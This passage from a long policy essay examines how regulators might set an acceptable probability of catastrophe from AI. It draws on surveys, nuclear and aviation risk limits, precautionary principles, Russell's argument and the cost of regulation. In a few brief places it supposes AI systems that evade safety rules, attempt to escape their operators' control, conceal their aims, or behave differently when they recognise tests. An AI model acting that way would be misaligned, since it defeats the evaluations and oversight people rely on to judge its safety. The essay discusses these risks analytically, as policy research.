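| Expected deaths per year over 75 years | About 590,000 | About 4.2 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | About 3,900 | About 28,000 |

Both results are so close to the published multiples that the researchers probably calculated them this way. If so, the arithmetic is reasonable but the comparison is misleading. Five crashes a day would kill people every day, whereas these forecasts describe a small chance of one enormous disaster and a large chance of none. Noetel calls this the level of risk that Australians "currently face", but the average covers the years to 2100, and most forecasters would expect the risk to change as AI does. About two-thirds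 of the deaths in the first column come from a 0.38 percent estimate that no one can test.

The 94 percent figure is harder to interpret. Someone who expects AI systems to be as safe as airliners may be thinking of a self-driving car or a medical chatbot, and probably hasn't agreed to a ceiling of 150 expected deaths a year from all AI worldwide. Taken literally, that ceiling would limit the yearly probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity to about one in 5 million.

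The survey's questions about trade-offs are more informative because they specify both the risk and what respondents would give up or gain. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. People with 40 years left to live who cared only about their own expected lifespan would accept up to a one-in-three chance of dying now for another 20 years. The respondents who refused the 1 percent risk must therefore care about much more than their own lifespan, or doubt they would get the benefits. Only 23 percent of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

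These answers imply very different limits. If half of the respondents refused a 1 percent risk and the other half accepted it or were unsure, the median person's limit might be near 1 percent when the benefits are that large. The 0.5 percent that would remain after the delay, spread over 75 years, is about one in 15,000 a year, or about 350 times the aviation ceiling. Respondents didn't contradict themselves, since supporting a delay doesn't mean accepting the risk left at the end of it. But a regulator who wanted a limit from this survey would have to choose which question to base it on, and that choice would affect the limit more than the respondents' answers would.

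### Procedures for choosing a limit

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to say who should set limits for AI, and 166 took part. The OECD, Oxford researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI ran the project jointly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the experts rejected leaving the job to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, to governments alone (−0.42). They favoured panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They also supported taking advice from academic institutions (1.43), the people most affected (1.04) and the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. One in five of the experts worked in the private sector and nearly a third lived in the United States, so the results do not represent public opinion.

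The same project ran a public consultation, open to anyone through the OECD's website between July and October 2024. Only 45 people took part, and at least three of them were also in the expert survey. The consultation had six open questions, mostly about computing power and other kinds of threshold. Neither the survey nor the consultation asked what probability of harm would be tolerable. When the experts were asked whether a company should be barred from releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold, their average answer was exactly zero, mainly because they don't trust current estimates of risk. So even if the public had chosen a number, it would be uncertain how much force it should have.

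The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals are a better precedent for setting a limit in public. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Commission held two workshops in 1981 where people from industry, universities and public interest groups discussed what the goals should be. It published a proposal for comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final goals in 1986. Outsiders could criticise the figure of 0.1 percent of existing accident risk before it took effect, but the commissioners, whom the President appoints, still chose it. Britain used a similar process. Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The Executive did so in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992.

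Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that American safety limits have largely come from broad public deliberation, which AI companies are now bypassing. They draw on Starr, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk, and that a society in which experts also decide how much risk to accept is becoming autocratic. The nuclear safety goals partly support their historical claim, but OSHA's one-in-1,000 benchmark doesn't, since it began as an example in a judge's opinion. Their point about AI companies is stronger, because a developer that estimates a model's risk and also decides whether it is acceptable fills both roles that Starr wanted to separate.

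Citizens have sometimes decided more directly. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the research planned at Harvard and MIT on recombinant DNA, a new technique for combining genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that the research might create a dangerous microbe. The council appointed a board, mostly of residents without scientific training, which heard experts on both sides for several months. In early 1977 the board concluded that the research could go ahead under stricter safeguards than the federal government required, and the council made those safeguards law. The board chose these precautions without stating an acceptable probability of an epidemic.

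No known citizens' panel has chosen a maximum probability of catastrophe from AI. In 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI, and their recommendations were qualitative. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a fuller, hypothetical exercise in which 100 British citizens, chosen by lot to match the population by age, education and other characteristics, meet for 60 hours, hear from experts and recommend how to deal with AI persuasion. The government promises only to respond publicly. That promise would not give a risk limit enough authority, because ministers could reject the panel's number and choose their own.

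### Framing and very small probabilities

The options a survey question offers can change which answer gets a majority. In January 2026, pollsters surveyed 2,010 people for the Australian foundation Minderoo (*AI attitudes report February 2026*, 2026). Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* reports that, given a choice of strict, balanced or minimal rules for AI, 36 percent chose strict rules and 53 percent balanced ones. When offered only two options, 69 percent favoured strict regulation. Noetel's result that 72 percent want the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation also comes from a two-option question, and it might look quite different with a middle option.

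Pollsters know that how they frame a question can affect the answers. YouGov said it had reworded a question about AI and extinction so that respondents did not have to assume that AI could end humanity. In the comments on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a post about an earlier Queensland survey, someone apparently writing for the researchers accepted that people might have answered differently if the questions had made the trade-offs more prominent. The 2025 survey included trade-offs, so its answers are more useful, but they still depend on the benefits and delays the researchers chose to offer.

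Surveys have more trouble with very small probabilities. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and League of Women Voters members to judge how often Americans die from each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones such as diabetes and stroke. In 1999 John Graham and the economist James Hammitt reviewed surveys that asked people what they would pay for small reductions in risk, and found that the amounts usually rose much less than in proportion to the reduction. If people would pay about the same to remove a risk of one in 10,000 as a risk of one in 100,000, a regulator can't use their answers to decide which of the two should be the limit. A slider like the one in the 2024 extinction question makes this worse because it moves in steps of 1 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is one in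 a million has to answer zero or overstate it 10,000-fold.

Defenders of public choice reply that these are faults of quick surveys, and that people who spend days on a question learn to handle it. There is some evidence that deliberation changes minds. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies brought random samples of customers together for a weekend to hear experts and discuss energy. The share willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52 to 84 percent. But if participants end up with opinions that most people don't share, the rest of the public may not accept the risk limit they choose. Defenders usually answer that a jury's verdict binds people who didn't hear the evidence, and people accept it because they trust the procedure. Citizens' panels have much less of that trust, since few governments have ever let one make a final decision.

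A more practical approach is to ask people about a tiny probability as a share of a familiar risk, as the nuclear goals do. A panel could debate whether AI may add a thousandth or a hundredth to an ordinary person's yearly risk of accidental death. Using the accident rate from the 1980s, experts could convert the answer into one in two million or one in 200,000 a year. The panel would still have to decide whether a disaster that kills everyone at once should face a stricter limit, but people can discuss that moral question without special training. Participants in the AI summit session that the OECD described said that a numerical threshold can hide how much it depends on value judgements, and this approach would make those judgements explicit.

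### Consent on behalf of other people

Even under a fair procedure, a majority may impose a risk on people who rejected it. Nevada's governor vetoed the Yucca Mountain waste site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto by an ordinary majority vote of members whose states wanted to get rid of their own waste. Some countries have fairer procedures, such as Finland, which gives local councils a veto over waste repositories on their land. The council of Eurajoki agreed to host one in 2000.

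A local veto works when a danger is mostly local. An AI catastrophe might reach everyone, and if every community had a veto, the most cautious one would set the limit for the rest. Defenders of majority rule can fairly say that no society asks each person to consent to each risk. People who live under a flight path didn't agree to every aircraft overhead, but they can vote, go to court and benefit from air travel, and they share the danger with the people who made the decision. Majority rule is easier to defend for AI than for Yucca Mountain in one respect, because the voters who accepted the risk would also bear it.

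Voters' approval of a risk limit doesn't justify it to people who had no vote. Australians are about 0.3 percent of the world's population and Americans about 4 percent. If American voters approved a yearly extinction risk of one in a million, roughly 96 percent of the people exposed would have had no say. People not yet born can't vote under any procedure, and could at most have representatives with a duty to speak for them. A worldwide panel is possible. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people from across the world by lottery, though no government had agreed to adopt their conclusions.

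Until such a body has authority, a country's voters have more right to tighten a limit than to loosen one, because people need others' consent to expose them to a danger but not to refrain from doing so. If Australians chose a stricter limit than Americans and applied it to companies in Australia, they would impose no risk on anyone abroad. They might, however, delay medicines and growth that poorer countries need more than Australia does. Jones's model implies that poor people should accept a much higher risk of extinction than rich people in return for growth. Few researchers have asked people in poor countries whether they would choose that, but if they would, a limit chosen by Australians would protect them from a risk that they might prefer to take.

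## Precautionary ceilings on catastrophic risk

A precautionary ceiling is a limit on catastrophic risk that no expected benefit can raise. Regulators weigh benefits against risks only below it. Without a ceiling, voters who badly want growth may accept a high risk of catastrophe, and so may the planner in an economic model. In Jones's model, for example, halving the death rate would raise the acceptable risk, but it would not change a precautionary ceiling.

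*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Berkeley researchers, states that "Intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit justifies giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. For risks that fall short of intolerable, it recommends that regulators give guidance on weighing benefits.

A good reason to ignore benefits above some level of risk is that developers estimate those benefits. They know more than regulators about what a model can do, and they profit from a high estimate. If a larger benefit always allows a larger risk, a company that can't make its model safer can claim that it is more useful. A fixed ceiling removes that incentive, but it also blocks any system that exceeds it, even one whose benefits really are enormous.

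### Three kinds of precaution

People who argue for a ceiling usually appeal to precaution, but they can mean quite different rules by it.

| Version | What triggers it | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Legal principle | A threat of serious or irreversible damage that scientists are unsure about | Governments may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Legal principle, strong form | An activity whose possible harms nobody fully understands | Nobody may proceed until the harms are understood or the activity's promoter shows that it is safe |
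| Maximin | A choice between options whose outcomes are known but whose probabilities are not | Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome |
| Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harms | A possible catastrophe, especially one without a reliable probability | Take special precautions, with a large margin of safety, by the cheapest effective means |

The best-known legal version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 UN Rio Declaration, which concerns when to act and sets no maximum risk. The strong form of the principle is much more demanding because it forbids any step not proven safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected it because it "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction also create risks, so the strong form forbids them too.

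*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) discusses an example of maximin by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A either pays $100 or gets the chooser shot. Option B either pays $50 or earns a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, which is sensible if nobody knows the odds. But if the chance of a fatal shot were one in ten million, using the value of a statistical life (VSL) would put the cost of that risk at $1, and the extra $50 would be worth it. Maximin would still select B, and for the same reason it would rule out ever crossing a road.

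The philosopher John Rawls recommended maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, only when the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. An AI catastrophe clearly meets the third condition. The second is doubtful, since a person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI could add. As for the first, experts do offer probabilities, but they disagree widely. When the true figure lies somewhere within a known range, Sunstein calls the situation bounded uncertainty, and maximin is sometimes unnecessary. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting whatever the exact figure.

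Sunstein usually defends cost-benefit analysis but makes an exception for catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three reasons for the exception. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And analysts may have no probability to multiply by the harm. Sunstein still counts costs, so his principle supports spending heavily on safety but does not set a maximum risk. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignores benefits when the worst outcomes differ, but it also ignores probabilities. A risk ceiling counts probabilities and ignores benefits, so none of the three reasons determines how high the ceiling should be.

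### The claim that states already have a duty

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument by these three law professors has four steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it covers health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
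2. Enough experts fear an AI catastrophe to make it a threat of serious or irreversible damage, so scientific disagreement doesn't excuse delay.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies too, and from threats that may never materialise.
4. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and regulate its development.

Their own footnotes contain much of the evidence against the first step. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards recognising it as customary law. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach may help to interpret a treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded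 in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment. In 2024 the law of the sea tribunal went further, advising that states must apply precaution to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea, but its opinion is not binding and concerns a treaty about the oceans.

The human rights step has firmer support, though the cases give it only limited help. The UN Human Rights Committee declared in 2019 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. In 2022 it considered a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about flooding expected in ten to fifteen years, but it did not find that Australia had violated their right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has held Turkey responsible for deaths at a rubbish tip where methane exploded. In that case an expert report had warned the authorities and nobody doubted that methane can explode, whereas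 experts dispute whether AI could kill everyone.

A duty to investigate AI risks and supervise developers is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to forbid dangerous systems. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others, so a court that accepted all four steps of their argument would still have no maximum probability of catastrophe to enforce.

Precaution better supports a government that wants to impose a ceiling of its own accord. When the WTO's Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos in 2001, it ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. However, the European Union lost an earlier case about hormone-treated beef because it had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. A country that wanted to restrict imported AI services would be wise to do a risk assessment first.

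### Guarantees for the worst events

Engineers sometimes avoid choosing a probability by requiring a system to survive a particular failure, however unlikely. They call this requirement deterministic because a design either passes or fails. For example, an airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic requirements with estimates of probability. The US Navy's submarine safety programme relies most on deterministic requirements. It doesn't certify submarines on probabilistic estimates, because nobody can verify them.

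Touzet and colleagues propose the same combination for AI. In one version, developers would estimate the probability of harm and regulators would compare it with a limit set in advance. For harms above a certain severity, Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability "must be zero" and that developers should provide deterministic proofs of safety.

Passing a deterministic test doesn't eliminate the risk, however. The take-off requirement covers the loss of one engine, but in 2009 birds disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York. The test avoids the need to choose a probability by listing the failures a design must survive, so it gives no protection against failures that aren't on the list.

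That list is especially hard to write for AI. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models can behave in too many ways for anyone to define a complete and stable set of accidents. Models can also find ways around safety rules, and developers can't directly test for a catastrophic loss of control. If some harms must have zero probability and nobody can prove that they do, it seems to follow that developers should not build systems that could cause them. Touzet and colleagues don't go that far, but they call for urgent research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

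### How much remains arbitrary

A regulator who sets a ceiling on catastrophic risk doesn't have to forecast economic growth or decide how to discount future lives, two of the most contestable choices in the economic models. The regulator still has to choose a probability, a period and a list of catastrophes.

No developer could demonstrate that its model meets a risk limit of zero, although zero looks like the one figure that needs no defence. Suppose a model goes through 3,000 realistic, independent trials without trying to escape its operators' control. By a standard statistical rule, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that it would try less than once in 1,000 trials. A million trials without an attempt would lower the bound to about three in a million, and a model that recognised the tests might behave differently outside them.

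The Berkeley recommendations show how hard it is to write an absolute rule. Their eight categories of intolerable risk include biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human oversight, but also toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Few people would forbid every system with any chance of contributing to discrimination, so an absolute rule needs a threshold of severity for each category. For weapons, the recommended threshold is a model "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. The researchers define "substantial" as greater than detectable, and they leave the percentages in some of their examples as x and y. Their stated aim is "good, not perfect" thresholds.

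The researchers give more precise advice on uncertainty. Suppose a regulator forbids any model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by ten percentage points, and a study estimates the increase at five points, with a plausible range from zero to twelve. The model passes if the regulator uses the average and fails if it uses the top of the range. They offer both methods and suggest more testing when the range includes the threshold. Using the top of the range puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who can reduce that uncertainty by running a larger study.

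Even a rule that seems to avoid probabilities requires a judgment of probability to decide when it applies. Gardiner limits maximin to "realistic" threats, since otherwise any imaginable disaster could block any action. But calling a threat realistic means judging it likely enough to matter. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a debate about whether AI systems might suffer. A common proposal is to protect any system with a significant probability of sentience, but nobody can say with confidence which systems reach that level.

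The range test partly justifies a ceiling's height. A regulator could set the ceiling at the loosest of the eight industrial limits, and someone who prefers the Swiss limit could support it as a minimum protection. But the test can't show that AI's larger benefits should never raise the ceiling, which depends on the argument about developers' incentives.

### When both options could end in catastrophe

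A precautionary approach is clear when only one option is dangerous, but not if refusing to build AI could also end in disaster. In the earlier example, an AI system would halve a 0.5 percent chance that other dangers kill everyone over the next century. If the system itself added a 0.2 percent chance of extinction, the total risk would be about 0.45 percent with the system and 0.5 percent without it.

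| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong legal principle | Blocks building, because nobody can prove the system safe, and blocks refusing too if refusal counts as a choice that creates risk |
| Maximin | A tie, because extinction is the worst outcome of both options |
| Ceiling of 0.1 percent on the risk from AI | Forbids building and leaves the higher total risk |
| Ceiling of 0.1 percent on the total risk | Forbids both options |
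| Lowest total risk | Build the system |

The ceiling on AI's own risk gives an answer, but following it here leads to four million more expected deaths. If the system added 0.3 percent instead of 0.2, the total risk with AI would be 0.55 percent and refusing would be safer. A tenth of a percentage point therefore changes which choice is safer, while the forecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament differed by more than two and a half points. Sunstein describes a similar impasse, in which a technology's costs and benefits both range from nothing to something enormous and neither has a probability. Comparing the ranges doesn't help because they overlap completely.

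One way to break the tie is to choose the option whose dangers are more familiar. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who defend precaution when one option is well understood and the other depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only known risks will make the unfamiliar option look too safe.

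Past survival can be used to estimate a limit on the risk from natural hazards. Humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for about 300,000 years, and the statistical rule used for the trials puts the chance of natural extinction below about 0.1 percent a century. (The inference is weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived could observe such a record.) The method doesn't work for engineered pandemics or nuclear war, which have been dangers for less than a century. Refusing to build AI would leave people exposed to these risks of unknown size as well as the natural ones.

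Waiting is often better than building now or never building. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), also by Sunstein, recommends buying an "option" when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood. This means accepting some loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A company that keeps a model on its own servers has such an option, because it can withdraw the model after discovering a danger. It loses the option once other people have copies of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Sunstein adds that irreversible harms may lie on all sides. People may die of a disease during the delay, for example, so the loss from waiting is sometimes large.

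### Learning from deployment

Howell (2024) draws the opposite lesson from uncertainty in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. She argues that risk management works only when people know the possible outcomes. Generative AI changes continually and enters complex human systems that nobody fully understands, so regulators can't prevent harms they can't foresee. In her view, some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would write rules for particular uses, rely on redress and insurance when something goes wrong, and avoid discouraging innovation.

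This argument is strong for limited harms. When a medical chatbot is faulty, its victims can be identified, they can sue the company, and others can learn from the record. Accidents have also taught regulators about catastrophic risks. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it led the nuclear industry to use probabilistic methods much more.

People could learn from Three Mile Island because the damage was contained. Druzin and colleagues respond to the call to wait for more knowledge by arguing that humanity may get only one chance with AI. They compare that call with the climate negotiations of 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." An AI system that concealed its aims could also seem safe for years before it caused any harm, so its deployment would mislead people about the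 risk.

Howell's objection exposes a weakness in ceilings, since regulators can't enforce them if nobody can estimate a model's risk. But without such estimates, nobody can promise that the harm will be small enough to learn from.

Redress also needs surviving claimants, a working court and a defendant with enough money, and a regulator can calculate when the money would run out. At $10 million a death, a company worth $1 trillion could compensate the families of at most 100,000 people. Beyond that point, the threat of damages can't make the company any more careful. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002) suggests that precaution might be a kind of insurance, which society pays for before the disaster. A regulator who accepted Howell's approach for smaller harms could apply the ceiling to harms too large for the company to compensate.

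## Applying the strictest existing standard to AI

Levelling up is one way for a regulator to set a limit on catastrophic risk from AI when existing risk limits differ. The regulator applies the strictest of them to AI, on the grounds that AI's worst case is larger than any harm those limits cover. If a country refuses to accept more than a certain chance of an accident that kills hundreds of people, it would be odd for it to accept a higher chance of one that kills everyone.

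### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Russell reasoned that if one in 10 million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow" (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*).

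The figures vary between accounts. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Russell again put the limit for European nuclear plants at one in 10 million, but said that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". A column by Tanit Koch gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million. The multiples depend partly on whose estimate of AI risk Russell uses. The three executives in Whitworth's article put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, while Russell told the summit that some engineers at leading companies put it at 60 or 70 percent. These estimates also cover the whole future, but he compares them with a yearly limit.

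The discrepancies between existing limits hardly affect his verdict on a risk that large. A 10 percent chance spread over ten years is about 1 percent a year, or about 100 times the loosest of the eight industrial limits, so a regulator could forbid it under any of them. Levelling up matters for smaller risks, between about one in 10,000 and one in a billion a year, where the existing limits disagree.

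Russell's starting figure of one in 10 million a year is stricter than the American and French standards for serious core damage, which are one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 a year. It matches an objective of the British nuclear regulator for accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, but the regulator's upper level for the same accidents is 100 times looser. Actual reactors have done worse than any of these figures. At least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown every 4,000 reactor-years, though most of those reactors were old designs.

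The step from meltdown to extinction is also hard to justify. Russell makes the limit ten to 100 times stricter, but extinction would kill at least 200,000 times as many people as Chernobyl, which killed between 50 and a few tens of thousands, depending on how many later cancers an analyst attributes to it. Kent scaled a British radiation limit in proportion to the number of deaths and arrived at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year, a million times stricter than the stricter of Russell's figures. Anyone who applies the strictest existing standard to AI therefore has to choose how the limit should tighten as the harm grows, and that choice affects the result more than which industry's limit they start from.

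### Which standard is the strictest

The aviation figure of one in a billion looks like the strictest in engineering largely because it applies to a single hour. The table restates some well-known limits per year of ordinary use, based on 3,000 hours a year for an airliner and 300 for a car.

| Hazard | Limit as written | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic failure in an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 1 in 330,000 |
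| Random hardware faults in a car's most critical systems, such as steering | 1 in 100 million per hour of operation | 1 in 330,000 |
| Structural failure of a US highway bridge | About 1 in 4,300 over 75 years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Cancer from a mutagenic impurity in a medicine | 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime | 1 in 7 million |
| British objective for nuclear accidents killing 100 or more | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 10 million |

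The limits for airliners, cars and bridges are almost the same once they share a unit. The aviation figure is looser still for the aircraft as a whole, because it applies separately to each type of failure. Official guidance on the rule explains how regulators arrived at it:

1. The historical rate of serious accidents was about one per million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours.
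3. New designs should do no worse than that.
4. An airliner has perhaps 100 types of system failure that could be catastrophic, so each may occur once per billion hours.

The guidance describes the number 100 as arbitrary. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is therefore a past accident rate divided by a round number. It still stopped new aircraft from being more dangerous than old ones, so it isn't a bad limit. But a regulator who copied it for AI because aviation is strict would be copying one share of a total risk that was 100 times larger.

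A limit set per reactor is also hard to adapt to AI. It makes sense for reactors because each one can melt down separately and harm its own surroundings, but any AI system that could cause extinction endangers everyone. A limit on extinction risk therefore has to cover all AI systems together, and regulators must then divide it among developers, much as the aviation authorities divided theirs among types of failure. Nobody knows how many models or copies regulators would have to plan for.

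### Strictness and correctness

A strict limit can be wrong. The Delaney clause forced the FDA to ban a dye whose estimated lifetime cancer risk was one in 19 billion, and few toxicologists would call that a useful precaution. Choosing the strictest limit on a list also tends to pick one that is too strict. Suppose ten regulators try to find the right limit, and each is equally likely to set it too strict or too lax. The chance that all ten are too lax is one in 1,024, so the strictest is almost certainly too strict. Adding an eleventh regulator can make the chosen limit stricter but never laxer, whatever that regulator's reasons, so the result depends on how many regulators are on the list.

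The objection is weaker if regulators err mostly toward loose limits. Industries lobby for such limits, and if they usually succeed, the strictest limit may be closest to what the public would want. But political pressure can also tighten limits. Fear of cancer produced the Delaney clause, and nuclear rules became much tighter after Three Mile Island, an accident that caused no immediate deaths. Anyone who applies the strictest limit to AI has to show which kind of pressure shaped it.

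Consistency doesn't favour the strict limit either. A government whose rules for two hazards conflict can remove the conflict by tightening one or loosening the other. Kent claimed that accepting the physicists' bounds on collider risk would be "wildly inconsistent" with some established policies. A defender of the collider could have agreed and called for looser radiation rules. Many people who think nuclear power is overregulated would welcome that.

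Russell's argument is conditional on endorsing the nuclear limit. It gives people who do a reason to accept a limit on extinction risk that is at least as strict, provided AI's benefits are not much greater than nuclear power's, but it gives no such reason to people who think the nuclear limit is absurdly strict.

### What else the argument needs

Supporters of levelling up need a further premise that favours the strict side. One candidate is that extinction is irreversible. Russell compares a future with AI systems more powerful than people to the whole world boarding an untested aircraft for a flight that never lands. A government that sets a limit too strictly can relax it later, but if it sets one too loosely there may be nobody left to tighten it. This is a good reason to be stricter about extinction than about recoverable accidents, including the worst industrial ones. But it doesn't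 establish how much stricter to be, and the delay caused by a strict limit isn't fully reversible either, because relaxing the limit later can't bring back people who died waiting for a treatment.

Lack of consent also favours strictness. Russell asks who gives developers the right to risk extinction "without asking us". His objection is a good reason not to apply NASA's limit for astronauts or Britain's limit for workers to AI. It doesn't settle which of the remaining limits to apply, because the British and Dutch limits for people who didn't choose the risk differ by a factor of 100.

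The most promising premise is that a limit that is too lax could do far more harm than one that is too strict. Excessive strictness would deprive people of some of AI's benefits for a while, whereas everyone may die if the limit is too lax. Supporters add that humanity can wait, because it faces no looming disaster that only superintelligence could prevent. When the probabilities are uncertain, a regulator should lean towards the less harmful mistake. How far to lean depends on how much harm strict limits do, and some economists think that harm includes deaths.

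### Deaths caused by the cost of safety

Money that people spend on complying with a rule is money they can't spend on doctors, safer cars or better food. If a rule costs enough for each life it saves, it may therefore kill more people than it protects. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, estimate that this happens when a rule costs more than about $100 million per life saved. Their formula is

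cutoff = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar that people spend on health

One estimate uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.4 million. Americans spend between 10.9 and 17.8 percent of their income on health care, depending on how insurance and public spending are counted. Health spending changes by about 0.7 percent for every 1 percent change in income, so a person who loses a dollar spends about 8 to 12 cents less on health. Dividing $9.4 million by the unrounded values of that 8 to 12 percent gives a cutoff between $75.4 million and $123.2 million. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021) raised the range to between $83.1 million and $133.8 million.

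If a rule costs the public $100 million, people spend about $10 million less on their health. The formula assumes that $10 million of health spending prevents roughly one death, so the rule has to save more than one life to reduce deaths overall.

Earlier researchers compared the death rates of richer and poorer people directly and got much lower cutoffs, between $8 million and $26 million for the United States. Critics pointed out that illness also makes people poor, and that education may explain both income and health. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a workplace rule on air contaminants because its cost might raise the death rate. Congress's auditors objected that nobody had shown that lower income caused the deaths. Studies of sudden windfalls give mixed support. One study of Swedish lottery winners found no effect on adult deaths, and other research found that old people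 with higher pensions died sooner. Broughel and Viscusi accept that the direct estimates are probably too low, but argue that income affects health over decades and mostly through childhood, which short studies miss.

Their own method avoids reverse causation, but it has to assume how many deaths the lost health spending would have prevented. They cite research on American states that expanded public health insurance for poor people, which put the cost at $327,000 to $867,000 per life saved. The cutoff would fall below $10 million if lost income cut spending that effective, and would be far above $100 million if people cut only care of little value. In an exchange in The Regulatory Review's *The Value of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020), Broughel later called the VSL flawed, and Viscusi replied that it had been the standard method for decades. The cutoff depends on the VSL, so Broughel's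 criticism also applies to his own estimate.

Though rough, the cutoff shows where stricter AI limits would stop saving lives. The table assumes that the cutoff is $100 million and that, without the stricter limit, AI systems would run the full risk the looser limit allows. It counts only the 8 billion people now alive.

| Tightening the yearly limit on extinction | Expected deaths prevented per year | Yearly cost above which the change would cause more deaths |
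|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | 792,000 | $79 trillion |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million | 7,920 | $792 billion |
| From 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 72 | $7.2 billion |
| From 1 in a billion to 1 in a quadrillion | 8 | $800 million |

A limit that held world output down by 1 percent would cost around $1.1 trillion a year. On these figures, it would be well worth the cost if it cut the yearly risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Cutting the risk further to one in 100 million, at the same additional cost, would cause more deaths than it prevented. The cutoff is probably lower in poor countries, where people have less spending to cut, so lost income might cause more deaths than these figures suggest. Counting 10 trillion future lives fully would strengthen the case for a limit, raising the figures in both columns about 1,250-fold.

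Strict limits can cause deaths as well as lost income. Critics of nuclear and drug regulators complain that these agencies take great care to avoid deaths from what they approve but give little weight to deaths from delay. Deaths from an approved drug can lead to lawsuits and congressional hearings, but patients who die waiting for a good drug usually have no idea that it existed. Economists who studied Germany's closure of its nuclear plants estimated that the coal and gas plants that replaced them caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution. The complaint is a serious objection to applying the strictest existing limit to AI, because that limit may come from the agency that ignored the most deaths. But Behrens and Özcan found that many agencies weigh a technology's advantages against its dangers, so the complaint doesn't apply to all of them.

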